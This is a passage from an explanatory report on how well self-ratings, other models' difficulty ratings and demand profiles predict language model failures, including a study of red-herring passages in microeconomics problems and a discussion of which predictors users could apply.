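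| Self-rating | Controlling for prompt length only | Controlling for difficulty for a language model | Controlling for difficulty for a graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.097 | 0.0078 | 0.0201 |
| Ability | 0.065 | 0.0075 | 0.0169 |
| Confidence | 0.061 | 0.0098 | 0.0184 |
| Understanding | 0.045 | 0.0050 | 0.0110 |
| Pleasantness | 0.016 | 0.0042 | 0.0068 |
| Relevance to goals | 0.016 | 0.0039 | 0.0067 |
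| Self-esteem | 0.014 | 0.0048 | 0.0062 |

The researchers stress that effort, ability and confidence mostly remain statistically significant after these controls. But effort adds less than a tenth as much once the equation includes difficulty for a language model. This suggests that self-ratings mainly reflect how hard a question is for models in general, which another model can judge without seeing the answer.

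Controlling for how hard a task is for a graduate reduces the self-ratings' contribution less, so difficulty for a person, at least as Claude Opus 4.7 estimates it, seems to overlap less with what the self-ratings measure. The harder tasks show no such consistent difference. Ratings from real people might give a different result.

In another experiment, six models could decline to answer hard questions after reflecting on aspects such as confidence and effort. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer every question. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 32% without instructions to reflect, 35% after reflecting on confidence, 39% after reflecting on effort, and about 42% after reflecting on confidence, effort and ability together. Even then, most of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2%.

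### Difficulty ratings on an economics exam

A rating made before a model attempts a task could help a user decide whether to give the model that task. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, collected such ratings for 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. The models rated each problem from 1 to 10 in a separate request, with instructions not to solve it.

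For every problem, Akimitsu also wrote a second version containing a red herring, a passage that looks useful but leaves the answer unchanged. The passage typically added 37 words to a problem of about 226. Each of 38 models attempted both versions five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, which produced 45,402 graded answers.

The next table divides the pairs of models and problems into four groups by the model's rating of the original version.

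| Model's rating | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage | Drop in points | Pairs in which the model never solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

Models' ratings identified the hardest problems, but accuracy was almost the same in the two easiest groups. Across all pairs, the correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. The figures for the four groups imply a ranking score of about 0.60. The relationship may be stronger for individual models, because a 6 from one model may mean the same as a 4 from another.

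The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points overall, and by almost three times as much in the easiest group as in the hardest. This is partly because a model that never solves a problem cannot do worse on it, and the hardest group has many more such cases. As a share of the original accuracy, the losses are closer, at 26% in the easiest group and 16% in the hardest. When Akimitsu left out pairs in which the model solved the original less than 20% of the time, the drop still shrank as ratings rose, but the trend was no longer statistically significant.

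The evidence for "more confident" in the title is also weak. The models rated difficulty, not confidence. They rated the versions with the passage as 0.18 points easier on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the errors are hard to spot. Models asked to explain did so about as often with the passage (92%) as without it (93%), and the answer followed from the stated reasoning about as often too (85% with the passage and 86% without). Models that reason by default lost 11 points of accuracy and those with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

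Asking a model the same question again is not a reliable check either. For models with no reasoning mode, the passage made answers slightly more consistent across the five attempts, even though fewer were right.

A demand profile might handle such passages better, because one of its scales covers identifying relevant information. A rater using that scale should give the version with the passage a higher level, whereas the models' overall ratings fell slightly. Akimitsu did not test this.

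### What a user could apply

All of these predictors work without access to a model's internal workings, but some require many graded answers from it.

| Predictor | What it requires | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Demand profile | Demand ratings for the new task and thousands of graded answers from the model | The demand ratings still apply, but someone must test the model again and refit the predictor |
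| One self-rating, such as effort | An extra request to the model | The user can ask again, but the same number may mean a different risk |
| Trained combination of self-ratings | Self-ratings and graded answers from the model | Someone must collect new answers and refit it |
| Another model's rating of difficulty | A request to a second model | The rating may be out of date if the new model is much stronger |

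Demand profiles suit companies that use one model for a lot of work. Once the answers have been graded, training the predictor takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. Zhou and colleagues also offer a smaller collection of 6,179 items that gives nearly the same ability profiles. An individual user would need someone else to publish an up-to-date profile of the model.

Self-ratings are easier to get but harder to turn into a rule for which answers to check. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, so checking every answer with an effort rating of 6 or more would flag fewer answers from a larger model. That is reasonable if the larger model makes correspondingly fewer errors, but the user needs graded answers to find out. The average of the seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone, while combinations trained on graded answers predicted it better.

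The ranking scores can also be used to estimate how much a predictor could help a user choose which answers to check. Suppose a model gets 16 of 100 answers wrong, about the error rate of o1 in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and a user has time to check 30. A random 30 would include about 5 of the wrong answers. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the 30 answers rated most likely to be wrong would include about 7 with a ranking score of 0.60, and about 9 with o1's score of 0.71 on new benchmarks. The user would still have to recognise which of the checked answers were wrong.

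None of the three studies tested whether people make better decisions when they see its predictions. Participants in study S2 recognised very hard questions and still accepted wrong answers to them, so warning people that a question is difficult may not be enough. Steyvers and colleagues improved people's judgements by matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, which suggests that a forecast of failure might work better as part of the answer than as a separate score.
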